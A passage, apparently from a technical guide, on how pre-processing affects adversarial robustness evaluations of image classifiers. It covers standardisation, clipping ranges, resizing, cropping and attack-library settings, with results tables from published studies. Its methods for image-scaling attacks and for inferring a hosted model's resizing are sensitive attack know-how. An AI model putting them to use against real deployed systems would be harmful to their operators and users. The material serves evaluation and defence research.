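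$$\frac{\|\delta_R\|_2^2}{\sigma_R^2}+\frac{\|\delta_G\|_2^2}{\sigma_G^2}+\frac{\|\delta_B\|_2^2}{\sigma_B^2}\le\varepsilon^2$$

where the three terms belong to the red, green and blue parts of the change. With equal σ, these changes form a ball of radius σε in pixel space. With unequal σ they form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the direction of the channel with the largest σ, so the adversary may change that channel more than the others. The reverse also holds. A ball in pixel space becomes an ellipsoid in model input space, and attack code that accepts a single L2 budget cannot represent it there.

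The distortion is small for photographs. With the ImageNet standard deviations, an L2 budget of 0.5 after standardisation allows a pixel-space change of 0.1145 if the adversary perturbs only the red channel and 0.112 if it perturbs only the green. The distortion can be much larger for other data. If two sensor channels have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the same budget allows a change of 0.05 in the first and 0.15 in the second.

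An L∞ budget is easier to convert, because an attack in model input space can reproduce it exactly with a separate limit of ε/σ for each channel. The sign of the gradient is also the same in both spaces, because σ is positive. An L2 attack moves in proportion to the gradient, and the pixel-space gradient is the model-input gradient divided by σ, so its steps point in different directions in the two spaces when σ differs between channels. The simplest remedy for every norm is to make standardisation the first operation of the model, so that the attack works on pixels and the software computes the gradient through the standardisation.

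### Clipping to the wrong range

An attack also has to keep its result a valid image, so it clips values that fall outside the permitted range. In pixel space the range is 0 to 1. In model input space it runs from (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ, the range Ma uses, and it differs between channels. With the ImageNet values, the limits are:

| Channel | μ | σ | Lower limit (pixel value 0) | Upper limit (pixel value 1) |
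|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 | 2.43 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 | 2.64 |

If the attack clips standardised values to 0–1, it can change pixels by far more than the perturbation budget allows. For red, standardised values of 0 and 1 correspond to 124 and 182 on the 0–255 scale, so clipping raises values below 124 to 124 and lowers values above 182 to 182. A red value of 20 changes by 104, thirteen times a budget of 8. The network then makes mistakes on a washed-out picture that no adversary within the budget could have produced, so its measured robust accuracy is too low.

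A milder version of the problem arises when the attack code accepts only one lower and one upper limit for all channels. alpaca describes this difficulty in the forum question *cleverhans clip min clip max when they vary by channels*, and the person who answered had seen people use the lowest channel minimum for every channel. With the values above, the lower limit for blue would be −2.12 instead of −1.80. This gives the adversary slightly too much freedom, because an attack with a pixel-space budget of eight steps could then push a blue value from 0 to −8, which no image file can store.

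### The same networks under two budgets

Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, measured the effect of the scale directly. Neuroevolution designs network architectures by simulated evolution, repeatedly altering candidates and keeping those that perform well. The researchers attacked six CIFAR-10 networks that other teams had already trained and published, none of them with a defence against adversarial examples:

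- WRN-28-10, a network designed by hand, which takes pixel values from 0 to 1 without further pre-processing;
- DENSER, an evolved network, whose pre-processing subtracts the training set's mean for each pixel position and colour channel;
- four evolved networks from a method called NSGA-Net, whose pre-processing standardises each colour channel.

Both experiments used the same numerical budgets, the common 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. In the first, the attacks changed pixel values, and each model then applied its own pre-processing. In the second, the attacks changed the values that reach the first layer. The second experiment excluded WRN-28-10 because its pixel values and first-layer inputs are identical.

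The table gives the accuracy on all 10,000 test images. The L∞ attack is BIM with 50 steps. The L2 attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, the strongest L2 attack in the study.

| Model | Clean | L∞, pixel space | L∞, after pre-processing | L2, pixel space | L2, after pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% | – | 0.08% | – |
| DENSER | 93.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.10% | 18.10% |
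| NSGA-M | 96.27% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 0.00% | 15.99% |
| NSGA-mA | 97.57% | 0.00% | 6.87% | 0.11% | 40.10% |
| NSGA-mB | 97.78% | 0.00% | 3.86% | 0.00% | 35.38% |
| NSGA-mC | 97.98% | 0.00% | 6.96% | 0.21% | 40.05% |

Under the L2 attack, NSGA-mC keeps 0.21% accuracy when the perturbation is measured in pixel space and 40.05% when it is measured after pre-processing. DENSER serves as a control because its pre-processing only subtracts a mean, which does not change the size of a perturbation. Its results in the two experiments differ by at most 0.03 points under any of the nine attacks.

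The choice of space also changes the ranking. Under the L2 attack in pixel space, DENSER is the most robust of the five evolved networks by almost 18 points. When the attack perturbs the pre-processed input instead, DENSER falls to fourth place, 22 points behind NSGA-mA. A paper that compared the architectures only after pre-processing would recommend the wrong one, at least against an adversary who supplies images.

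The researchers also checked whether the pixel-space results hold when the altered images are saved as ordinary 8-bit files, which store only whole steps from 0 to 255. They rounded every value and ran the models again, and no accuracy changed by more than 0.21 points. Rounding removes little of either perturbation, because an L∞ change of 8/255 is exactly eight steps and the L2 budget of 0.5 averages about 2.3 steps per value when spread evenly over the image. They did not round the images from the second experiment, where the L2 budget is about 0.125 in pixel space, or roughly 0.6 of a step per value. Rounding would probably matter more there.

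### Whether standardisation harms robustness

Valentim and colleagues conclude that perturbations reach the NSGA-Net models about four times larger than the budget. They think some pre-processing enlarges the perturbation before it reaches the first layer, which makes the attacker's task easier and may harm robustness. They suggest that evolutionary methods could search over the pre-processing as well as the architecture.

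The factor of four is correct, but for a finished network it has no effect on robustness, because the first layer can absorb the standardisation. Take a single weight w and a bias b in that layer:

$$w\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b=\frac{w}{\sigma}\cdot x+\Big(b-\frac{w\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer that takes the pixel value x directly, with a larger weight and a different bias. For the red channel on ImageNet, a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.18 and the bias falls by 1.06. If the original convolutional layer pads the image border with zeros, the new one must pad it with the channel mean. The new network has no standardisation step, gives the same output as the original for every image and has the same adversarial examples.

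Standardisation also enlarges the picture's contrast by the same factor of four, so the perturbation does not grow relative to the picture. Multiplying the inputs by 1,000 and dividing the first layer's weights by 1,000 would make the perturbation reaching the first layer 1,000 times larger without changing any prediction.

The two experiments therefore measured the same networks under two different budgets, and the results fit on one robustness curve. NSGA-mC's accuracy under L2 changes is 97.98% at a budget of zero, 40.05% at about 0.125 and 0.21% at 0.5. Under L∞ changes, it is 6.96% at about 2/255 and zero at 8/255. The researchers' advice to state all model-specific pre-processing still holds, because a reader needs σ to work out which budget an attack used.

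Standardisation could still affect robustness through training. If two networks start from the same random weights and one receives standardised inputs, that network begins about four times as sensitive to a change in the pixels. Many training recipes also penalise large weights, and a network with inputs from 0 to 1 needs larger first-layer weights to compute the same function. The two networks might therefore learn different functions. But many networks apply batch normalisation after the first layer, which cancels a uniform factor in the input, so the effect could be small. It is unclear from theory which network would end up more robust.

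Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give a reason to take the possibility seriously. They altered CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits in ways that preserved the images' meaning, then trained and tested models on the altered versions. Ordinarily trained models reached comparable clean accuracy on each version, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models differed significantly between versions. Similar clean accuracy therefore does not show that two ways of preparing the data are equivalent for robustness. However, they changed the images themselves, whereas standardisation only changes the units, so their result does not show that standardisation has such an effect.

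Valentim and colleagues propose retraining all their models under identical conditions, mainly to find out whether the differences between them come from the architecture. Retraining would also show the effect of standardisation, but this would require several training runs with and without it, using one architecture and one recipe, and attacks in pixel space. For undefended networks, the budgets would have to be much smaller than 8/255, because every model in the study scored zero at that budget, which would hide any real difference.

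### When the wrong space makes a model look weaker

Attacking the model input made the NSGA-Net networks look more robust, but it makes the CERN classifier described earlier look less robust. The classifier's software standardises each window of signals by that window's own mean and standard deviation. Fink and colleagues prove that, for any budget above zero, an attack on the standardised window can choose inputs that do not correspond to any real signal.

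When each window is standardised with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signal (1, 2, 3), for example, becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If an attack adds 0.1 to the first standardised value, the mean is no longer 0, so no signal could have produced the result. Dividing the budget by σ does not solve this problem, because μ and σ change when the adversary changes the signal. With the fixed μ and σ used for photographs, every standardised input within the clipping range corresponds to some image, apart from the rounding of pixel values.

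Fink and colleagues measured the error on 296 test windows, on which the network's clean accuracy was 93.9%. They attacked the network with PGD in three ways. The first modelled the whole pipeline, the second kept the mean and standard deviation fixed at their original values, and the third could change the padding zeros. They then rebuilt the signals from the altered inputs and counted only valid signals that fooled the complete system. The table gives their results with the ART library.

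| Attack | Robust accuracy reported by the attack | Robust accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Models the whole pipeline | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Keeps mean and standard deviation fixed | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| May change the padding zeros | 71.6% | 91.9% |

The figures for the two flawed attacks differ by 9 and 20 points before and after the check. Across the study's two libraries, ART and Foolbox, the gaps range from 9 to 23 points.

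The check does not repair the evaluation. The attack that models the whole pipeline found more valid adversarial examples than either flawed attack, so 86.8% and 91.9% are too high. The flawed attacks used their search on examples that no real signal could produce, and removing those examples left a weak attack. For the padding error, the figure before the check is about 12 points below the correct attack's 83.8%, and the figure after it is about 8 points above.

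Robust accuracy was 9.5% under a Foolbox attack that changed the standardised window freely, within one budget for all values, and 79.4% under an attack that modelled the pipeline and a realistic kind of noise. Two differences contribute to this gap of 70 points. The Foolbox attack ignored the padding and the standardisation, and it could change the two signals independently, whereas the realistic noise mostly affects both monitors together. When the researchers made the Foolbox attack respect the padding and renormalise the window, robust accuracy was 66.9%, which suggests that pre-processing accounts for most of the gap.

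They solved this by writing the standardisation and padding as an extra layer in front of the network. The attack then changes the signal, and the software computes the gradient through the extra layer. They also set the budget as a fraction of each monitor's standard deviation (10% for the noise the monitors share and 2% for the noise specific to each). One absolute budget would have been disproportionately large for a monitor whose signal varies little.

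### Testing a network with the wrong normalisation

A third kind of error occurs when evaluators give a network inputs on a different scale from the one used in training. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found an example in work by Ranjan and colleagues. Optical flow networks estimate how far each point in the picture has moved between two successive video frames. Ranjan and colleagues attacked several of these networks by pasting a small patterned patch into both frames.

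Two of the networks, FlowNetC and FlowNet2, were trained on inputs scaled to 0–1 with the mean of each colour channel subtracted. Ranjan and colleagues tested them on inputs scaled to the range from −1 to 1, which doubles the contrast. The first layer's weights were not adjusted to compensate, so the function tested differed from the one that training had produced.

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the attack with both kinds of scaling. The table gives the average error in pixels between estimated and true motion, with the patch placed where it did the most damage.

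| Network | Input scaling | No attack | Small patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | −1 to 1 | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC | As in training | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2 | −1 to 1 | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2 | As in training | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

Without an attack, the wrong scaling raised the error by 26% for FlowNetC and 17% for FlowNet2, but its effect under attack was far larger. The large patch appeared to add 31 pixels to FlowNet2's error with the wrong scaling, but added about 3 with the correct scaling.

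Schrodi and colleagues consider the original finding still valid, because the patch more than quadruples FlowNetC's error even with the correct scaling. But FlowNet2, which looked clearly vulnerable in the first test, is about as robust with the correct scaling as the other networks in the study, apart from FlowNetC. Because the patch attack has no ε, an evaluator could make this scaling error even after handling every budget correctly.

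### How attack libraries handle the scale

Some libraries fix the scale. According to its documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020), *AutoAttack* requires a model that accepts values from 0 to 1, so any standardisation has to happen inside the model. Torchattacks requires images in the same range. On its issue tracker, talrub (2024) asked why the attack could not use standardised images, since the network had trained on them. A contributor replied that the algorithms assume inputs between 0 and 1. The network can still receive the values it trained on if the standardisation is part of the model.

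Other libraries let the user specify the scale. In Foolbox, the user sets "bounds", the lowest and highest possible pixel values (usually 0 and 1, or 0 and 255), and "preprocessing", a mean and standard deviation. The user passes in ordinary images, and the library standardises them before they reach the network. For TensorFlow models, the default mean is 0 and the default standard deviation is 1, which leaves the data unchanged. The current Foolbox documentation also describes a function that switches a model to different bounds and adjusts the pre-processing to match. A budget of eight intensity levels is 8 on the 0–255 scale and 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, so evaluators should check the budget whenever they switch.

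The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which Valentim and colleagues used, has an argument called "clip_values" for the valid range. This argument is optional for at least some model types, so an attack can run without a stated range.

Such settings help only if the user fills them in. If a data-loading script has already standardised the images and the user leaves the library's pre-processing at its default, the attack works in model input space. According to Fink and colleagues, both ART and Foolbox assume this by default. Neither library can detect from the input values alone whether they have been standardised.

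Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, ask users of CleverHans, an older library, to prepare their own data and to report enough about the pre-processing to make results comparable. Yet their sample sentence for reporting a result gives only the library version, the attack, "eps of 0.3" and the accuracy, so a reader would not know whether 0.3 applies to pixel values or to standardised ones.

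### Signs of a scale error in reported numbers

The most useful check is to attack an undefended model. On CIFAR-10, strong iterative attacks in pixel space reduce such a model's accuracy to almost zero at the common budgets. In the Valentim study, WRN-28-10 scored 0.00% for L∞ and 0.08% for L2. If a paper reports 40% for an undefended model at an L2 budget of 0.5, the attack was probably run on standardised inputs or failed for another reason.

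DENSER's pre-processing cannot change the scale, so its 18.10% accuracy seems likelier to come from an attack that got stuck than from real robustness. The accuracy fell from 30.76% with ten steps of BIM to 21.76% with 100 steps and to 18.10% with restarts, so a stronger attack would probably have lowered it further. DENSER was also the least robust of the six networks under the single-step L2 attack. Valentim and colleagues call the 18.10% result surprising and leave the cause to future work.

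A robustness curve can help distinguish the two explanations. If the attack perturbed the standardised inputs, the curve has a normal shape but stretches along the budget axis by a factor of 1/σ, so accuracy should approach zero at about four times the expected budget. If the search got stuck, the curve may level off above zero however large the budget.

For adversarially trained models, the reader has to compare the result with known figures. Croce and Hein's tables for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 list a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the model from Mądry and colleagues and 57.20% for the best model without additional training data. These tables date from around 2020 and the researchers no longer update them, so RobustBench is the better reference for new models. If robust accuracy changes by roughly four points per step on the 0–255 scale, as in the TRADES example earlier, then testing at 2/255 instead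 of 8/255 would add about 24 points, and a model with a true robust accuracy of 50% would appear to score about 74%. A gain that large from a minor change to the training method is a reason to check the attack code.

Clipping errors show up at the start of the curve, where the budget is zero. There, the attack should leave the image unchanged and the accuracy should equal the clean accuracy. If it is lower, the attack code is probably damaging the images. Readers can also compare a model's clean result with the one its developers published. In the optical flow case, the error was already too high without an attack.

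The description of the setup may also contradict itself. If a paper states that the inputs were standardised with the ImageNet means, that ε was 8/255 and that the attack clipped values to 0–1, then either the standardisation took place inside the model, which is correct, or the attack clipped the wrong values. The reader cannot tell which from the mean and standard deviation alone. In a comparison of several models, it is also a warning sign if most of the standardised models do far better than the others. When Valentim and colleagues ran the L2 attack after pre-processing, three of the four standardised networks kept between 35% and 40% accuracy, compared with 18% for DENSER.

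## Resizing, cropping and image resolution

Standardisation rescales each pixel value, so a reader who knows σ can convert a perturbation budget exactly. Resizing and cropping are harder to account for because they discard or merge pixels. An adversary who supplies a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel photograph to a network with a 224 by 224 input controls about 3.1 million values, but the network receives about 150,000. How much of a perturbation reaches the first layer depends on the operation, the norm and whether the attack accounts for the operation.

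### Cropping, selecting and averaging

Many ImageNet pipelines crop the central 224 by 224 pixels from a 256 by 256 image. The crop removes 23% of the pixels, and changes to those pixels cannot affect the prediction. An attack that spreads its change evenly over the whole image therefore uses 256/224, or about 1.14, times the L2 budget it needs. An adversary who knows about the crop can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. The L∞ norm is the same either way, because changes of 8/255 at the border do not increase a maximum that is already 8/255.

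Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps about one pixel in 21, so the L2 norm of an evenly spread change is about 4.6 times (1,024/224) that of the part that reaches the network. An adversary who knows which pixels are kept can leave the others unchanged, and the smallest L2 change that fools the system is then the same as for the network alone.

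Some resizing routines average instead, replacing each block of k by k pixels with its mean. To raise one output value by d, the adversary has to raise the mean of k² input values by d. The cheapest way in L2 terms is to raise all of them equally, which costs

$$\sqrt{k^2 d^2}=kd$$

With k = 4, raising an output value by 0.02 can be done by raising each of the sixteen input pixels it averages by 0.02, a change with an L2 norm of 0.08. Changing only one of those pixels would take 0.32. The same effect on the network therefore needs an L2 change k times larger before the averaging than after it, so an L2 budget of 0.5 after the averaging corresponds to 2.0 before it. The L∞ norm is 0.02 in both cases.

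With cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, the extra L2 norm comes from perturbing pixels that are then discarded, which a better attack avoids. With averaging, it comes from measuring the perturbation at a different resolution, so it remains even for the best possible attack.

The L∞ equivalence under averaging has one exception, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If half the pixels in a block are fully white and half are fully black, the adversary can brighten only the black ones, so a budget of 8/255 can raise the block's mean by only 4/255. Where contrast is very high, perturbing the photograph is therefore slightly harder than perturbing the resized image.

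### Why L2 budgets do not carry over between resolutions

If an image has D input values and none of them changes by more than ε, the sum of the squared changes is at most Dε². Taking the square root gives

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{D}$$

The table shows this limit for colour images of three sizes.

| Image size | Input values (D) | Largest L2 norm at ε = 4/255 | Largest L2 norm at ε = 8/255 |
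|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 6.09 | 12.17 |
| 288 × 288 | 248,832 | 7.82 | 15.65 |

The same L∞ budget allows an L2 norm seven times larger at 224 by 224 pixels than at 32 by 32, while a fixed L2 budget becomes tighter as images grow. The usual CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5 averages about 2.3 steps per value at 32 by 32, but only a third of a step at 224 by 224. Keeping the average at 2.3 steps would require a budget of 3.5.

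Researchers have not settled on one L2 budget for ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) use 2 for images of 224 by 224. For other sizes, they scale the budget in proportion to the side length, which keeps the average change per value constant and gives about 2.9 at 320 pixels. An unscaled budget makes the adversary weaker at higher resolution, but they point out that scaling is not neutral either. A budget of 2 is enough to change four values from 0 to 1, and 2.9 is enough for eight, so scaling arguably makes the adversary stronger by letting it do more damage in one place.

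Another option is to divide the norm by the number of input values. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, do this for the L1 norm, with an average change of 4/255 per value on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This corresponds to a total L1 budget of about 48 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 2,360 for an image of 224 by 224, whereas Singh and colleagues use 75 on ImageNet. A reader who sees only "4/255" could mistake the averaged budget for the standard L∞ one, although Shirian and Vadaei let single values change by around 12/255.

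### RobustBench's rule for ImageNet

ImageNet models differ in how they resize and crop images. RobustBench lets each model keep its own resolution and cropping, which Croce and colleagues regard as a design choice like the architecture. RobustBench tests every model with the same L∞ budget of 4/255, whatever its input size, because an L∞ limit applies to each input value separately.

A single L∞ budget works for models with different input sizes because averaging and cropping barely change the size of an L∞ perturbation. A budget of 4/255 on the resized image is therefore roughly equivalent for models with 224-pixel and 288-pixel inputs. A single L2 budget would favour models with larger inputs.

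Croce and colleagues describe the search spaces as "not fully comparable". An attack on the 288-pixel model can adjust 65% more values than an attack on a 224-pixel model, and the 288-pixel model also receives more detail. The leaderboard therefore compares complete models, including their input resolution, so part of one entry's lead over another may come from the resolution and not from the training method.

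### The effect of test resolution

Singh and colleagues trained models on 224 by 224 images, then tested the same weights at other sizes to measure the effect of resolution alone. The table gives the AutoAttack results for their largest convolutional model.

| L∞ budget | 192 px | 224 px | 256 px | 288 px | 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
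| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, robust accuracy rises by 1.2 points when the test size goes from 224 to 256 pixels. Singh and colleagues call the improvement surprising because a larger image gives an L∞ adversary more input values to perturb. Robust accuracy probably rises because the model classifies larger images better, and at small budgets this gain outweighs the adversary's advantage. But at 8/255, the model is less robust at 288 and 320 pixels than at 224.

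All eight models with a reported best test size gained robust accuracy when tested above their training size, by 0.2 to 2.2 points at 4/255. A paper that tests at 256 pixels could therefore gain a point or two over one that tests at 224. A fair comparison of training methods would use one test size for both models or the best size for each.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples become easier to craft as resolution rises. They shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate networks on each size. They attacked each network with a form of PGD that looks for the smallest successful change, and recorded the mean squared change per input value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For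 the most robust network at each size, this fell between 64 and 400 pixels by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on a task of identifying which image generator made a picture.

That conclusion depends on measuring the change per value. The total L2 norm is the root-mean-square change per value multiplied by the square root of the number of values. The table gives both measures for two adversarially trained networks, with the change per value in steps on the 0–255 scale.

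| Network and task | Change per value, 64 px | Change per value, 400 px | Total L2, 64 px | Total L2, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, food photographs | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| MobileNet, image generators | 2.2 steps | 0.1 steps | 0.93 | 0.32 |

On food photographs, fooling the 400-pixel ResNet-50 takes a smaller average change per value than fooling the lower-resolution one, but a total L2 change more than twice as large. Testing both with an L2 budget of 3 would therefore make the 400-pixel network look far more robust, while fixing the average change per value would make it look less robust. The 400-pixel MobileNet is more vulnerable by both measures, so the change of units cannot explain every drop in robustness. Part of the MobileNet's drop may come from training, because each image size required its own training run.

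*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also reports that vulnerability rises with resolution, for networks that distinguish dogs from churches with about 99% accuracy. Neither result contradicts the finding of Singh and colleagues, who modestly changed the test image size for an already trained network.

### Small images in large networks

The problem also arises in reverse, when researchers enlarge small images to fit a large network. An adversary who alters a 32 by 32 image before it is enlarged to 224 by 224 controls 3,072 values, while one who alters the enlarged image controls 150,528. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) compares the two attacks on detectors that flag images unlike the training data. The detectors were harder to fool when the attack altered the small images.

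When an image is enlarged by nearest-neighbour or bilinear interpolation, true robust accuracy under the same L∞ budget ε cannot be higher on the enlarged image than on the small one. Both methods copy values or average neighbouring ones, so a change of at most ε in the small image is still at most ε in the enlarged image. An adversary who perturbs the enlarged image can therefore make every change available to one who perturbs the small image, and many more.

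There is no such ordering for L2 budgets. Copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block multiplies the L2 norm by seven, so a change of 0.5 to the small image becomes 3.5 after enlargement. If a paper applies the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 to enlarged images, the adversary can vary pixels within each block, but its total change must be much smaller relative to the image. The network will probably look more robust than under the standard CIFAR-10 test.

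### Query attacks that ignore the pipeline

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much efficiency an attack loses if it does not account for resizing and cropping. They attacked a ResNet-18 that takes 224 by 224 pixel inputs, with four existing attacks that use only the predicted label. They allowed each attack 5,000 queries per image and tuned its settings separately for each kind of pre-processing. Their results give the average L2 size of the adversarial changes over 1,000 ImageNet test images, measured on the image that the adversary supplies.

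They also built versions of the attacks that account for the pipeline. These shrink or crop the image as the system would, run the ordinary attack on the result, and then calculate the smallest change to the original image that produces the altered small image. For resizing, this calculation has an exact solution because each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels.

The table gives the results for HopSkipJump, the strongest of the untargeted attacks. The wasted effort is the first distance divided by the second. The change of units is the second distance divided by 3.6, the distance without pre-processing.

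| Pre-processing | L2 distance, pipeline ignored | L2 distance, pipeline known | Wasted effort | Change of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | – | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.17× | 1.00× |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.46× | 1.03× |
| Bicubic, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 4.58× | 1.25× |
| Bilinear, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 4.25× | 1.67× |

When an attack ignores the pre-processing, the perturbation distance increases by a factor close to the one predicted from the image sizes, which is 1.14 for the crop and 4.6 for the resizing. When the attack accounts for a crop or nearest-neighbour resizing, the distance is almost exactly the same as for the network alone.

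Bilinear and bicubic resizing also change the units. The bilinear routine in this experiment combines only the four nearest original pixels for each output pixel, however large the original is. If the four have equal weights, the necessary L2 change doubles, and if one pixel has all the weight, it stays the same. The measured factor of 1.67 lies between these limits, but it may be slightly too high because the method minimises the change to the small image first. Another of their attacks, which works on the full image throughout, reached an L2 change of 5.6 instead of 6.0. A routine that averaged all the original pixels would raise the necessary L2 change by a factor of about 4.6.

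Sitawarin and colleagues report that pre-processing makes existing attacks up to seven times less effective, and their introduction compares a distance of 28.5 with one of 3.7. The detailed results show that 28.5 is for HopSkipJump against nearest-neighbour resizing with the attack's default settings. Since this kind of resizing does not change the units, the whole gap is due to the attack's inefficiency. Better settings reduce the distance from 28.5 to 16.5, and knowledge of the resizing reduces it further to 3.7. Bilinear resizing also shows a sevenfold gap, 25.5 against 3.6, but a factor of about 1.7 in that gap comes from a change of units.

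Allowing more queries did not fix the problem. When the researchers varied another attack's limit from 500 to 50,000 queries per image, the distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored nearest-neighbour resizing still needed changes about 4.5 times larger. An evaluator who used only such an attack would wrongly conclude that nearest-neighbour resizing makes a system more robust.

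A white-box attack that computes gradients through the pipeline avoids this waste, because the gradient is zero for every pixel that the pipeline ignores.

### Examples transferred from another model

Resizing and cropping affect transfer attacks differently, because the adversary finishes the example before the target applies these steps. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* measures the effect in its benchmark, TA-Bench. The researchers took 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten of their target models classified correctly and crafted adversarial examples from them on a ResNet-50 substitute, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

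Restoring each target's own resizing and cropping, which earlier tests had often skipped, raised average accuracy under attack from 86.16% to 87.79%. The attack fooled the targets on 12.2% of the images instead of 13.8%, so skipping the step had overstated the attack's success by about an eighth. Neither cause of the gap in the query experiments fits well here, because resizing does not change the units of an L∞ perturbation and the adversary did not search against the target. Resizing and cropping probably blur and shift the perturbation so that it no longer lines up with the features it exploited on the substitute model.

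The effect is small compared with that of the choice of attack. The strongest combination of techniques in the benchmark reduced accuracy to 42.42%, averaged over all substitute and target models. A difference of 1.6 points would still matter when two transfer attacks have similar results. The benchmark recommends crafting adversarial examples from images resized to the substitute's default size without cropping, since the adversary does not know what the target will crop.

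### The resizing routine

Libraries implement bilinear resizing differently, so "bilinear, 224 by 224" does not fully describe a resizing step. Some libraries compute each output pixel from only four original pixels, while others use anti-aliasing, which takes a weighted average over a wider area when an image shrinks. The choice affects the L2 distances above and determines whether the image-scaling attacks described earlier work.

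Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, tested such an attack with TensorFlow's resizing function. Lohn hid a small image inside a 2,000-by-2,000-pixel photograph by overwriting only the pixels, about 9% of the total, that the function uses when shrinking the photograph to 299 by 299. The table gives the accuracy of an Inception network on 1,000 ImageNet images, counting the label of the large photograph as correct.

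| Resizing | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with a hidden image |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow default | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| With anti-aliasing | 85.0% | 82.1% |

With the default setting, the network almost always classified the hidden image. Turning on anti-aliasing, which takes a single argument in the code, restored nearly all the accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about two points. A network with a 224 by 224 input did not recognise the hidden images in the same files, although its accuracy on the large photographs fell from 71.3% to 34.3%. The effect therefore also depends on the exact output size of the resizing step.

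Library defaults also differ. In 2020, according to Lohn, TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default, while Pillow, which PyTorch's image tools used, was less so. Defaults can change between versions, so a paper needs to name the library and its version.

When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to RobustBench, they found that switching versions of PyTorch and its image library, torchvision, changed a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of the 5,000 test images. They suspect the cause is small differences in pre-processing functions such as resizing, and they fixed the versions in the benchmark's requirements. The effect is too small to change the overall ranking, but if a published clean accuracy cannot be reproduced exactly, the resizing code is worth checking before the model.

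### Hosted models with undocumented resizing

When a company hosts a model, testers may not know how the system resizes the images they send. They can still measure the robustness of the whole system by defining the perturbation budget on the submitted file. But without knowing the resizing method, they cannot convert that budget to the model's input, or tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack changed pixels that the system discards.

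Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, showed that the resizing step and the classifier interact. Their attack searches for weaknesses in both together, using only the predicted labels. It succeeded against most existing defences for the resizing step, and they also demonstrated the problem on a commercial image analysis service.

An adversary can often work out a model's pre-processing by querying it. Sitawarin and colleagues first search for two images that differ by one step in a single pixel value but receive different labels. Almost any further change to the pair would alter at least one label. They then guess a resizing method and modify both images in ways that this method would remove completely. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. They tested the procedure on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a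 model-sharing platform, and could check most answers against published settings. Identifying one of the commonly used resizing methods took about 49 queries on average, and searching all sizes from 200 to 800 pixels took about 630. Undocumented resizing therefore gives little protection, and evaluators should assume that the adversary knows the resizing method.

The method may be harder to apply to hosted models that take images and text together, because it needs a repeatable label for each image and these models produce free text that can vary between identical requests. Some may also choose the resized dimensions based on the image's shape or divide a large image into tiles. An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by sending images at the documented input size, if there is one, and repeating part of the test at other sizes. If the results change with image size, the resizing is affecting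 the measurement. The report should then give the file format and dimensions, the model version and the test dates, because the provider can change the resizing without changing the model's name.

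## Rounding, compression and random transformations before the model

An attack that ignores resizing wastes changes on pixels that the system discards. Other pre-processing steps can leave an attack with no usable direction in which to change the image. Systems may round pixel values, compress images as JPEG files, shift or rescale them at random, or clean them with a second neural network. Since 2017, researchers have proposed all of these steps as defences, often reporting high robust accuracy. In many cases, the step had mostly disabled the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

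### How a step hides the gradient

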